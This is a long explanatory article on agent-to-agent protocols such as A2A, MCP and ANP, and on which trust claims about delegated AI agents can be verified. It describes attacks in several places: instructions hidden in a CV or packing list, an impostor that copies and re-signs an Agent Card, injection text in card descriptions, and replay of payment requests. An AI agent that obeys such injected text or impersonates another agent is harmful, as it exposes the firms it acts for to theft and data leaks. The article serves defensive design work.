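# Agent-to-agent protocols and whether trust between AI agents can be verified

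## Delegation between agents and what it would mean to verify trust

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that completes tasks by taking actions such as searching, filling in forms, running code and sending payments. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose task it is. The agent's provider is the organisation that runs it and controls its code, model and cryptographic keys. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the ambition of having programs find each other online and cooperate on their users' behalf back to the 1990s. It argues that the obstacle was that individual programs could not reason well enough to be worth connecting, rather than any limit of the network. Language models changed that, and in April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which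 agents from different companies discover each other and communicate.

An agent that cannot do part of a job can now hand that part to another company's agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job, because whoever delegates also passes on authority to act and some responsibility for the outcome. The agent that hands over the task is the client agent, and the one that takes it on is the remote agent, or sub-agent. If the sub-agent delegates in turn, the handovers form a delegation chain, and each handover is one hop.

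Suppose a small firm asks its agent, A, to arrange a shipment abroad for at most 2,000 euros. A has no customs expertise, so it hires B, a customs agent run by a second provider. B prepares the declaration, calculates the duty, and hires C, a third provider's payment agent, to pay it. The firm chose A but not B, and A may never receive any information about C. Each provider sees the messages that reach its own agent but not what happens inside the other two.

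### Signatures, tokens and injected instructions

A digital signature uses two keys, one that B's provider keeps private and one that it publishes. Signing a message combines it with the private key to produce a short string, and anyone with the public key can check that string against the message. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. The *digital signature* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, lists three services: the signature authenticates the origin of the message, protects its integrity, and stops the signer from later denying having signed it. None of these establishes that the message is true, so a customs declaration with a valid signature can still be false.

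An access token is a credential for permission. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the latest draft of a web standard for granting limited access, describes it as representing a set of access attributes such as scope and lifetime. The firm's bank might issue A a token good for payments up to 2,000 euros until Friday. The bank applies its policy once, when it issues the token, and the machine that later receives the token only has to check that it is valid. The draft explicitly states that OAuth does not authenticate users, so a valid token does not show who is using it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that anyone who holds a bearer token, a common type, can use it without proving possession of a key. If C's logs leak such a token, whoever finds it can spend the firm's money.

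Prompt injection is text in an agent's data that the agent obeys as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a CV with hidden text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. In the shipment, the exporter's packing list might contain a line in white type telling the agent to send a "port release fee" to some account. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because its instructions and the packing list reach it as one stream of text. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate the attack, and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. Signatures and tokens don't help much, because the packing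 list may carry the exporter's genuine signature and B orders the payment with its own token.

### Six claims inside "A trusts B"

Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X". Trust depends on X because the firm might trust B with a customs declaration but not with its payroll. Even when X is fixed as "get this shipment through customs", the sentence combines at least six claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

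1. B is who it says it is. B's Agent Card, the document in which an A2A agent states its name and skills, names a well-known customs broker, but a reseller is answering. The reseller has a token of its own and does honest, correct work.
2. B has permission for what it does. The token ran out an hour before B filed a flawless declaration.
3. B is competent. B has no reliable way of classifying lithium batteries, guesses the tariff code, and this time guesses right.
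4. B ran what it says it ran. The provider advertises one model and quietly runs a cheaper one, which happens to be good enough for the job.
5. B's result is right. Everything about B is in order, but the exporter misstated the weight, so the duty is wrong.
6. B will behave as intended. The declaration is perfect, and B passes the firm's customer list, which it had permission to read, to a competitor.

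Each claim can also be true when the others are false. The real B, with a valid signature, can file a faulty declaration using an expired token. A thief can present valid authority with a copied bearer token. An impostor may know customs law better than B does. Special hardware may correctly report which program ran, even if the program is useless and its operator unknown. An agent may pick the right tariff code by chance. And an agent with a false name, no permission and no knowledge of customs may still be trying its best to help the firm.

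Recent papers already make some of these distinctions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the certificates used by ordinary secure websites authenticate domains but don't verify conduct. On competence, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that Agent Cards are self-reported and raises the question of who vouches for their accuracy.

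How much each claim matters depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues rank tasks by how easily someone can check the outcome. A formally checked proof requires almost no trust in its author, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted delegate or intensive oversight. The shipment involves both kinds of task. A can check the duty receipt against the customs office's records, after which B's competence hardly matters for that receipt, but A has no similar way to check what happened to the customer list.

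C adds six more claims, which B has to judge rather than the firm, even though the firm's money depends on them. Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains for a related reason. If every agent carries out any request that breaks no hard rule, a small misunderstanding at the first hop can travel to the last without anyone questioning it.

### Trust, reliance and assurance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a study of workplaces, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the one who trusts, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) draws on the same definition for AI agents that write code. In the shipment example, the firm is the vulnerable party, because A is software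 and has no money to lose. "A trusts B" is therefore shorthand for an arrangement in which A hands B the task and the firm bears the loss if B behaves badly.

On this definition, a person can be predictable without being trusted. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news, so nobody will risk telling him anything. People can also cooperate without trust, as when two employees work together smoothly only because a powerful manager would punish any foul play.

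Reliance is weaker than trust. To rely on something is to plan on its happening, and people rely on chairs and alarm clocks. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Trust*). One well-known test is whether failure would be a betrayal or only a disappointment. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and quotes Annette Baier's example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

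By that test, it is unclear whether anyone can trust software at all, and *Honesty and Its Limits* takes no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person. The question is less pressing for hired agents because B has a provider, a company that can make and break promises.

NIST defines assurance, by contrast, as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved, and adds that assurance is typically relative to specific claims and comes from evidence. B's signature on the declaration gives the firm assurance about the first of the six claims and almost none about the sixth. "Verifying trust" is therefore a slightly loose phrase, because people verify claims, and each claim they verify leaves the firm less exposed. The Stanford entry notes that if the other party were guaranteed to do what it was trusted to do, there would be no need to trust it.

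*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the trust mechanisms in current agent protocols into six types: brief (signed credentials, typically from a third party), claim (what the agent states about itself), proof (cryptographic evidence of what it did or ran), stake (money it forfeits for misconduct), reputation (other parties' ratings) and constraint (technical limits on what it can do). Hu and Rong conclude that none suffices alone. Their comparison is conceptual and includes no experiments, but the weaknesses they list for each type are familiar. They would require proof and stake for high-impact actions, but they concede that even proof guarantees "integrity, not alignment", since an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy.

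### What a formal proof consists of

Formal verification is the strictest kind of evidence available for any of these claims. It is a mathematical proof, or an exhaustive computer search of the kind known as model checking, that a model of a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. For the 2,000-euro limit, the model would be a simplified description of A, B and C as programs that hold keys, exchange messages and spend money. The property is the statement about spending that someone wants to prove. The adversary is a list of what attackers can do: say, read, drop, replay or alter any message, but not forge a signature. The assumptions cover everything else, for example that the keys stay secret and that C's real code does what the model of C does. In symbols:

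$$H \vdash \forall E \in \mathcal{E}: (M \parallel E) \models \varphi$$

Given the assumptions $H$, the model $M$, running alongside any adversary $E$ from the class $\mathcal{E}$, satisfies the property $\varphi$.

What a proof establishes depends on the choice of $\varphi$. Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the payments C makes on the firm's token. The limit could mean that $p_i \le 2000$ for every $i$, or that $\sum_i p_i \le 2000$. An attacker who replays a request for 1,200 euros takes 2,400 euros from the firm without violating the first version. Even with a valid proof of that version, the firm could end up 400 euros over the limit set by the second. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it), makes the general point that a proof of a misstated theorem passes the checker while establishing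 nothing.

The choice of $\mathcal{E}$ matters just as much. If it contains only outsiders on the network, the theorem does not cover a C that logs in properly, follows the protocol and inflates its invoices.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a verification result is everything that must be sound for the result to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, credits the concept to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security and says the base includes the models of system components and the proof-checking tools. The checker can be small enough for people to read, which can greatly reduce how much of the derivation they must take on trust. But no checker can settle whether the theorem means what its readers take it to mean, because that question lies outside any formal system.

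*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) points out that any attack on a system with a security proof must contradict at least one of the proof's hypotheses, and recommends this as a heuristic for attackers. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) describes how this approach worked against two hardware designs for isolating sensitive programs, both of which had formal security proofs. Researchers identified nine assumptions, including that the isolated software cannot access unprotected memory, and showed how attackers could exploit such assumptions to break the designs.

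Proofs can be effective for the parts of a system they cover. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and most of it comes with a proof of correctness. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the problems found were in the verified parts, and that CompCert releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers. Most of the bugs were in the unverified last step, which prints the assembly instructions. But no proof about a real-world artifact is self-contained, as *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) points out. Its own results assume that the device does not malfunction.

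Trusted bases also differ from one result to the next, so the word "verified" conveys little until someone lists what it rests on. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, do this for chains like the one in the example. In their design, each provider's server signs a fingerprint of every output its agent releases, and both providers sign each handover between them. Applied to B, the list comes to four items:

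| Part | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| B's server software | It signs exactly what B released | The signature no longer shows what B sent |
| B's signing key | Only B's provider holds it | A thief can sign as B, though a fake handover from A would also need A's key |
| Register of approved providers | Someone vets new entries | A self-enrolled impostor looks like a legitimate provider |
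| Checking program | It applies every rule | It can accept invalid evidence |

The language model is not in the table because Liu and Yu assume it may be hostile. If the packing list hijacks B, the design produces an accurate, signed record of a bad payment order, which helps investigators afterwards but does not stop the payment. Producing this evidence added about 5% to the mean time per task, which rose from 770.8 to 813.1 milliseconds in a test on a single machine where one agent discovered another through its Agent Card. All 30 tasks passed verification. Keeping attackers out of the register is harder, and Liu and Yu state that their protocol does not protect an open ecosystem in which an attacker can register itself as a provider.

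## What the protocols specify and what they leave out

A2A is a set of rules for web requests between agents. It specifies the format of what they send each other and the order of the steps, but each provider decides how its own agent does the work. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, according to Ghumare's two-part guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026). The first stable version, v1.0, followed on 12 March 2026. On 17 August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also looks after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to connect to tools and databases.

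A minor revision, v1.0.1, followed in May 2026, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity and permission tools for agents, and its article looks for gaps in the A2A specification. AGNTCY offers to fill these gaps, so it has some interest in making them look large, but most of what it reports is easy to confirm in the specification.

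### One exchange, step by step

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is built around four kinds of object: the Agent Card, the message, the task and the artifact (a task's output). All four appear when A hires B to clear the shipment through customs.

A starts by fetching B's Agent Card, normally from a fixed path on the provider's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A can also get the card from a registry, but A2A has no standard registry, so how A heard of B in the first place is outside the protocol. B's card might look like this, without optional extras such as separate login requirements for each skill:

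```json
{
  "name": "Customs Agent B",
  "description": "Prepares customs declarations and calculates duty.",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Provider B Ltd",
    "url": "https://provider-b.example"
  },
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agents.provider-b.example/a2a/v1",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
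  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": {
      "oauth2SecurityScheme": {
        "flows": {
          "clientCredentials": {
            "tokenUrl": "https://login.provider-b.example/token",
            "scopes": { "declare": "Request customs declarations" }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
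  "skills": [{
    "id": "import-declaration",
    "name": "Import declaration",
    "description": "Classifies goods and prepares the declaration.",
    "tags": ["customs", "duty"]
  }]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` field lists B's addresses in order of preference, and A uses the first one it can handle. The name `capabilities` is slightly misleading, because the field covers optional protocol features such as live updates. The `skills` field describes what B can do for a customer, in the provider's own words. The `provider` block is optional, so a valid card doesn't have to name the company that runs the agent.

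A's language model will often read this text when it decides which agent to use, and a dishonest provider can exploit that. Ghumare cites two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, or hide a prompt injection in the descriptions and example prompts.

Next A has to log in. It learns from `securitySchemes` that B accepts OAuth tokens and where to request one, then obtains the token outside A2A. AGNTCY points out that when two agents belong to different companies, somebody usually has to register A in advance with B's login server, exchange a secret and manage it, once for every partner and every agent. Two agents that have never interacted can therefore read each other's cards immediately, but may have to wait for their owners to arrange the registration before A can log in.

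Once A has a token, A attaches it to every request. If B offers an extended card, A can also ask for it after logging in. The extended card lists skills that the public card leaves out, and B can return different versions to different clients.

The token travels in the header of the web request, and the message itself has no standard place for the sender's identity. The guide *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* specifies that A2A messages carry no user or client identity, which both sides establish at the transport layer (the web connection underneath). B can therefore tell whose token arrived, but the message does not show that a particular small firm is behind the request.

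A can now send B a message made up of parts, each of which is text, the bytes of a file, a link or structured data. A might send one text part asking B to declare the shipment within a total budget of 2,000 euros, and attach the packing list as a PDF. The message has no standard field for a budget, so B receives the limit as a sentence, and its model will probably read that sentence alongside anything the exporter has hidden in the packing list.

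There is also no field for the skill that A wants, so B has to work out from the text that A is asking for an import declaration. B's language model may be able to do this, but AGNTCY objects that policy software has nothing to check, because a program that permits declarations and blocks payments needs the request to name one or the other. AGNTCY proposes an extension, an optional add-on that both agents agree to use, in which A would state the skill, the action and the resources involved. This statement could only narrow A's existing permissions, because otherwise a dishonest client could claim authority that it does not have. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

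B may answer a simple question with a direct reply. For a customs declaration it opens a task and returns the task's ID. A task has nine possible states:

| Kind | States | What it means for A |
|---|---|---|
| Active | submitted, working | B has the task and may still be working on it |
| Interrupted | input required, authorisation required | B is waiting for something |
| Final | completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | The task is closed, and any further message to it produces an error |
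| Placeholder | unspecified | The state is unknown |

A can follow the task by asking B repeatedly, by keeping a connection open for live updates, or by giving B a web address for notifications. In each case, B itself reports the task's state. "Completed" means that B considers the declaration finished, and no other party has to agree.

### The pause for authorisation

Suppose B has hired C to pay the duty, and C will not pay without a human's approval. C moves its task to the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and normally has to attach a message explaining what it needs. B cannot give the approval, so it moves its own task into the same state, which passes the request to A, and A asks the firm. The A2A Protocol specification provides for this kind of chain. However, each agent writes its own explanation, and no rule requires B to forward C's wording, so the firm may be approving B's account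 of what C asked for.

If the firm's bank issues a credential approving the payment, the specification recommends but does not require that C receive it directly, outside A2A, because a credential sent back down the chain is exposed to every agent on the way. If the providers send it down the chain anyway, the specification likewise recommends that they make it usable only by C and encrypt anything sensitive so that only C can read it.

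It is less clear what the firm has approved. In the working draft of the specification that AGNTCY quotes, A2A "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the resulting authorisation. Agents must not treat the pause itself as permission or assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task. Any further meaning has to come from the agent's own code, the credential's issuer, or an extension.

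Suppose the firm approves 800 euros of duty, and an hour later B asks C, in the same task, to pay a 90-euro handling fee. By default, the first approval does not cover the fee. But the draft allows C's provider to program C to treat an approval as covering the whole task, and the firm has no standard way to find out whether it has. AGNTCY wants a standard authorisation object that would tie an approval to one task, one action and a short lifetime, but acknowledges that its own service does not issue one yet.

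### What comes back, and what stays hidden

When B finishes, it returns the declaration as an artifact. An artifact has an ID and one or more parts, with an optional name and description, but no standard field for a signature. HTTPS protects the declaration on its way from B's server to A, but once A has saved it or passed it on, nothing in the format shows that B wrote it. The signed outputs Liu and Yu designed would fill this gap, but they are an addition to A2A.

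B also keeps the official record of the conversation. Under the A2A Protocol specification, the remote agent decides which messages go into the task's history, and clients must not rely on messages to deliver critical information. If the firm later insists that A told B about the lithium batteries, that message may be missing from B's history. A can keep its own log, but B could dispute it because neither side signed anything.

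All of this happens under opaque execution, the design rule that agents need not reveal their reasoning, memory or tools to each other. According to Ghumare, the client gets only a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through. It does not learn which model the other agent used or which databases that agent consulted.

The rule has considerable advantages. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* treats a remote agent as an ordinary web application, whose customers never see inside the server either, so companies can reuse their existing security tools. Competing providers would also be much less willing to take part if they had to expose their prompts and internal systems. But A2A by itself gives A no evidence about what B ran.

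### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The specification grades its rules with three keywords common to internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY a free choice. These are the main security rules, sorted by which agent has to follow them:

| Level | B, the remote agent | A, the client agent |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | Use encrypted connections in production; authenticate every request; check authorisation on every operation; show callers only the tasks they have a right to see | Check the credentials on incoming notifications; refuse expired or revoked keys when verifying a card's signature |
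| SHOULD | Log security events; keep audit trails for sensitive operations; have a way to revoke credentials; limit the rate of requests | Verify the certificate of B's server; verify at least one signature before trusting a card |
| MAY | Sign its card; consider the requested skill or action when authorising; use message IDs to spot duplicates | Keep its own store of keys for known providers |

As the table shows, B must authenticate A, but A is only advised to verify that it is talking to B. A client agent that skipped the certificate check and ignored the card's signature would be badly built, but it would still conform to v1.0, and it could send the firm's customs papers to an impostor.

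B's own duties are also weaker than they seem. It has to check authorisation on every operation, but the specification lets each agent define its own authorisation model. One firm and sensible rule is that B should return the same error whether a task doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else, so that callers can't discover other customers' tasks by guessing IDs. Beyond that, if B's provider let any logged-in customer read any task, it would be hard to identify a rule the provider had broken.

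The optional check for duplicates matters for the firm's 2,000-euro limit. In A2A, sending a message MAY be idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. If the connection drops before C replies and B sends its payment order again, A2A allows C to ignore the repeated message ID and pay twice. The firm then loses money as it would in a replay attack, though the cause is an unreliable network.

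Card signing is also optional, and sources describe its benefits differently. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) presents signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare says that a signature protects the card against tampering, but that A still has to decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. Ghumare's account is more accurate, since an impostor can sign its own card with its own key. Even the protection against tampering works only if one side signs the card and the other verifies the signature. AG2's *Card Signing* describes signing and verifying as independent features of AG2, a framework for building agents, and a developer has to switch on each one.

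### Eon's experience in production

Eon, a cloud data company, ran into two of these gaps while building Buzz, an assistant that answers employees' questions about their company's data. Rachel Neriya Schifter explains in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an August 2026 article from the Agentic AI Foundation, that Buzz passes each question to one of a set of specialist agents. About twenty of them run inside the same service and need no protocol, but three had to move out. One holds sensitive credentials that Buzz should not have, and another changes on a different schedule from the rest. The third is an agent that a customer may have built, whose source code Eon will never see.

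Eon could have written its own connection for the first two. For the customer's agent, it needed a contract that neither side had written for the other, and A2A provided one. An administrator pastes in an address and credentials, Buzz reads the Agent Card, and the next question can go to the new agent. Eon generates the routing instructions from the card, so the agent's description of itself helps determine when Buzz calls it. This is convenient, but it means that routing can depend on a description nobody has checked.

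The first gap was that A2A had no standard place to state who had asked a question. When Buzz sent a question to a remote agent, that agent would therefore have answered as a generic service account. But the correct answer can depend on who is asking, because "active customer" can mean different things to different teams at Eon's customers, and people have different rights to see data. Eon's engineers wrote the user and the session into the context ID, a label that A2A provides for grouping related messages. The remote agent extracts the user from the label and reads the data catalogue with that user's token.

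Schifter warns that this works only because Eon controls both ends. Version 1.0 advises clients against inventing context IDs unless they know how the server will treat them. B would also need separate evidence, such as a token issued to the user, before relying on a name in a label, because A wrote that name.

The second gap, which Eon found to be the biggest, is provenance, the record of where an answer came from. The article's example is an answer stating that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week. A second person can't check that number without knowing which data and definitions lie behind it. Eon wrote its own extension to carry this information. In the shipment, B's duty calculation has the same weakness. A2A will deliver the figure, but it doesn't require B to include the tariff code, exchange rate or tariff version it used.

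This is one company's account, and Eon was still using version 0.3 of the protocol. Version 1.0 also has no place for identity or provenance, so upgrading would not have closed either gap. Schifter would still choose A2A again, mainly because Buzz can read a new agent's skills as data at runtime.

### MCP, the Agent Network Protocol and ACP

Eon also uses MCP heavily, and Agentic AI Foundation reports that MCP and A2A can be distinguished by who interprets the answer. An MCP server might return rows from a database and leave the calling agent to interpret them, while a remote agent reached through A2A also interprets them. In the shipment example, A could look up a duty rate through MCP, but it would use A2A to have B decide which tariff code applies. B may then use MCP to reach its own databases, so a single job can involve both protocols.

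MCP makes it somewhat easier to limit what an agent does, because each request names the tool. A program that sees the request can allow a tariff lookup and refuse a payment, and AGNTCY currently applies its own policies at this point. However, MCP does not solve delegation. AGNTCY notes that neither protocol specifies what happens when an agent needs authority it does not have. MCP's developers are also adding long-running tasks through an optional extension, which has its own pause state called `input_required`. If that becomes standard, the same approval could have two names in one chain.

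MCP's specification states that developers should get the user's consent before an agent calls a tool, but that the protocol cannot enforce this. A2A's authorisation pause gives an agent a standard way to ask for consent, though each agent decides when it has to ask. Neither protocol requires a shared audit record. Ghumare reports complaints from developers that one request can now cross from A2A into MCP and that each layer keeps separate logs. Developers can at least search for A2A's task IDs.

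Revocation is weak in both. OAuth servers can cancel tokens they issued, but how well this works depends on the server and on how often the receiving side checks that a token is still valid. In A2A, the client agent can ask for a task to be cancelled, but the specification doesn't guarantee success. Even a successful cancellation doesn't withdraw a credential that B or C already holds. If the firm changes its mind about the shipment, A can ask B to cancel its task, but A has no direct way to reach C and relies on B to pass the message on before C pays.

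The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a separate open-source project, starts from identity. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name that its owner can create without a central registry and that links to the agent's public key. In ANP's version, the identifier leads to a file on the owner's web domain, so verification still depends on trusting the domain name system. B can check A's signature without having registered A beforehand, which removes much of the paperwork described above. MCP is moving in a similar direction. Its July 2026 revision recommends that a client with no prior registration with the other side identify itself with a web address where it publishes its details and keys.

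ANP also lets an agent reserve certain keys for actions that need a person's explicit approval. This handles consent more directly than A2A does, although B has to trust that A's provider actually asked someone. B can use a valid signature from A to verify who sent the request, but not how much authority the firm gave A or whether the firm has since withdrawn it. The signature also doesn't provide an audit record of what B did next.

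IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) was briefly another way for agents to call each other. According to Ghumare, it merged into A2A in August 2025, so developers starting now don't need to consider ACP's rules separately.

### How widely agents use A2A

Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports more than 150 organisations, while Google more cautiously wrote of over 100 technology companies in April 2026. Both figures count supporters, and a company can support the project without running any agents. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports production systems in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, and support built into the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These are the project's own claims, without figures for how many tasks cross from one company to another.

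Agents that strangers can find are less common. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a July 2026 assessment from a company that audits websites, calls cards standard inside enterprise agent platforms but "still rare on the open web". *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a census by the web services directory APIs.io, nevertheless lists 421 providers that publish one. It counts 258 cards (61%) that pass every structural check, 124 that fail an important one, and 36 at an old address that a v1.0 client will not check. APIs.io concludes that the format is "fragmenting faster than it is spreading".

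That conclusion may be too harsh, because the census seems to mix up two versions of the protocol. Its stated standard is version 1.0, but it counts `supportedInterfaces`, a field that v1.0 requires, as a mistake. Some of the 124 failures may therefore be valid v1.0 cards. The census also errs in the other direction by passing many cards that declare version 0.3. The safest conclusion is that a few hundred providers publish cards and that an agent can't count on being able to parse all of them. Even a passing card would give little reason to trust an agent, because the checks cover only the card's structure.

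Companies with working products also still use version 0.3. Eon is one example, and Corti's *A2A Protocol* states that the company's v1 interface implements 0.3 and lacks features of the newer version. The software libraries also lagged behind the specification. The JavaScript one reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification did, according to Ghumare. Agents built on v1.0 therefore still have to deal with older ones, and the specification allows for this by treating any request without a version header as 0.3.

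## Identity: proving which agent is on the other end

Before A sends the firm's customs papers to B, it should check that B's card comes from the broker it names. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes the signature on the Agent Card as the protocol's only means of verifying an agent's identity at discovery. The signature is optional, and what it proves depends on where the client gets the key.

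### Checking a signed card

A client that checks a card thoroughly goes through five steps:

1. Put the card in canonical form. Two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or field order, and either difference would break a signature. A therefore removes the `signatures` field and most default values, sorts the field names and deletes the spaces.
2. Hash it. A joins the signature's header to the canonical card and computes a short digest of the result.
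3. Find the public key. The header contains a key ID, `kid`, and may contain `jku`, the web address of a set of public keys. A can fetch the key from there or use one it already holds.
4. Verify the signature against the digest with that key.
5. Decide whether to accept the signer.

To take a small piece of B's card, suppose the provider's file contains this:

```json
{ "name": "Customs Agent B",
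  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "extensions": [] } }
```

The canonical form is `{"capabilities":{"streaming":true},"name":"Customs Agent B"}`. The empty list disappears because it is a default value. If $c$ is the canonical card, $h$ the header, $b$ a standard text encoding and $s$ the signature, then under the common algorithm ES256 A computes

$$d = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(b(h)\,\Vert\,\texttt{.}\,\Vert\,b(c)\big)$$

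and checks that $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, d, s)$ is true for the public key $pk$.

The A2A Protocol specification requires any client that verifies a signature to perform the first four steps, but it lists no step for deciding whether to accept the signer. An impostor can therefore copy B's card, change the address to its own server, generate a new pair of keys and sign the result. It publishes the new public key on its own website and puts that location in the header as the `jku`. A fetches the key and the signature verifies, because the holder of the matching private key did sign this card. To conclude that B's provider signed it, A must also know that the public key $pk$ belongs to B's provider, and the only evidence for that is an address the impostor chose.

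The signature also covers the header, so nobody can change the `jku` on a genuine card unnoticed. But this doesn't stop an impostor from signing a header of its own. An attacker could also delete B's signature, which leaves a valid unsigned card, and A would notice only if it expected a signature.

The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has dealt with the same weakness in JSON Web Tokens, which share the cards' signature format. When a token names its issuer, the receiving application must check that the key belongs to that issuer and reject the token if it doesn't. Applications should also avoid blindly following a `jku`, for instance by checking it against a list of allowed locations. Otherwise an attacker could set the `jku` to an address on a company's internal network and have the company's server send a request there.

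The safety of this check depends on the few lines of code that choose the key. In AG2's example, the function that supplies the key ignores the address in the card and always returns a key the developer already has, so the impostor's card fails. Ghumare's example looks the key up in a published key set, which is safe only if the lookup restricts where that set can come from. AG2's approach works for partners who have exchanged keys but not for strangers, and much of A2A's purpose is to let agents find and hire strangers.

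The text of a card can be unreliable even when the right company has signed it. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. They classed one as malicious because its description tells other agents that its own product, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for crypto analysis.

### Ways to anchor a key

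To accept a signer, A needs an anchor that connects the public key to a party it can name. The most familiar anchor is a web domain. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls `provider-b.example` and signs a statement that ties a key to that name. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an identity and trust layer for agents, notes that such a certificate doesn't show who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. It also doesn't show that `provider-b.example` belongs to the broker the firm has in mind, since anyone who registers a lookalike domain can get a valid certificate for it.

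A provider can also publish the key in the domain name system. Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes a scheme in which the domain's record lists the agent's address and public key together, and the agent has to produce a signature that matches the key. According to the documentation, a successful check proves that the endpoint holds the key, but doesn't authorise an action or describe what the agent can do.

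Inside a company, an agent is usually identified by a workload identity, a credential for one running program. Under SPIFFE, a widely used standard for these credentials, an issuing server verifies properties of the program, such as the machine it runs on, and then gives it a short-lived certificate. With mutual TLS, both ends of a connection present certificates, so the service being called can also identify its caller. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, rates SPIFFE and related IETF work as the most mature option for authentication, but adds that it authenticates the container and not the content. If B's model has just obeyed an instruction hidden in the packing list, B's certificate remains valid. A also has no reason to accept certificates from B's internal server unless the two companies have agreed to recognise each other's.

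The decentralised identifiers of the Agent Network Protocol let strangers check each other's signatures, but an identifier alone doesn't show that B is a customs broker. To show that, B can present a verifiable credential, a signed statement from an issuer about the identifier's holder. A customs authority could issue one to each licensed broker. A would still need to get the authority's key from a reliable source, but would have to do this for only one authority instead of hundreds of brokers.

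AGNTCY's registry derives an agent's identifier from a login system the company already uses, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. It links the identifier to a record of the agent's keys and to an Agent Badge, a verifiable credential that can contain the whole Agent Card. An Identity Node publishes the badge so that A can check it without having contacted B before. However, organisations can also register identities they issued themselves, so A learns little from a badge without checking who issued it. AGNTCY acknowledges that trusting the issuer is a separate decision.

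| Anchor | Whom A has to trust | How to revoke a key |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain and certificate | Certificate authorities, the domain registrar, and whoever controls B's site | The authority revokes the certificate; B removes a card-signing key from its published set |
| Key in a domain record | The domain name system and whoever can edit the record | B changes the record, and old copies expire |
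| SPIFFE with mutual TLS | The company's issuing server and the machines it relies on | The server stops renewing the certificate, which soon expires |
| Decentralised identifier with credentials | Whoever controls the identifier, and each credential's issuer | The owner replaces the key; the issuer withdraws the credential |
| AGNTCY's registry | The badge's issuer and the operator of the Identity Node | The issuer withdraws the badge or replaces the key in the record |

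Revocation works only if A finds out about it. The A2A specification forbids clients to use a revoked key, but its rules on card signing don't say how to find out whether a key has been revoked. If B's key is stolen after A has saved it, and A doesn't check it again, A will go on accepting cards signed by the thief. Planned key changes are easier because a card can carry several signatures, so B can sign with both its old key and its new one until its customers have switched.

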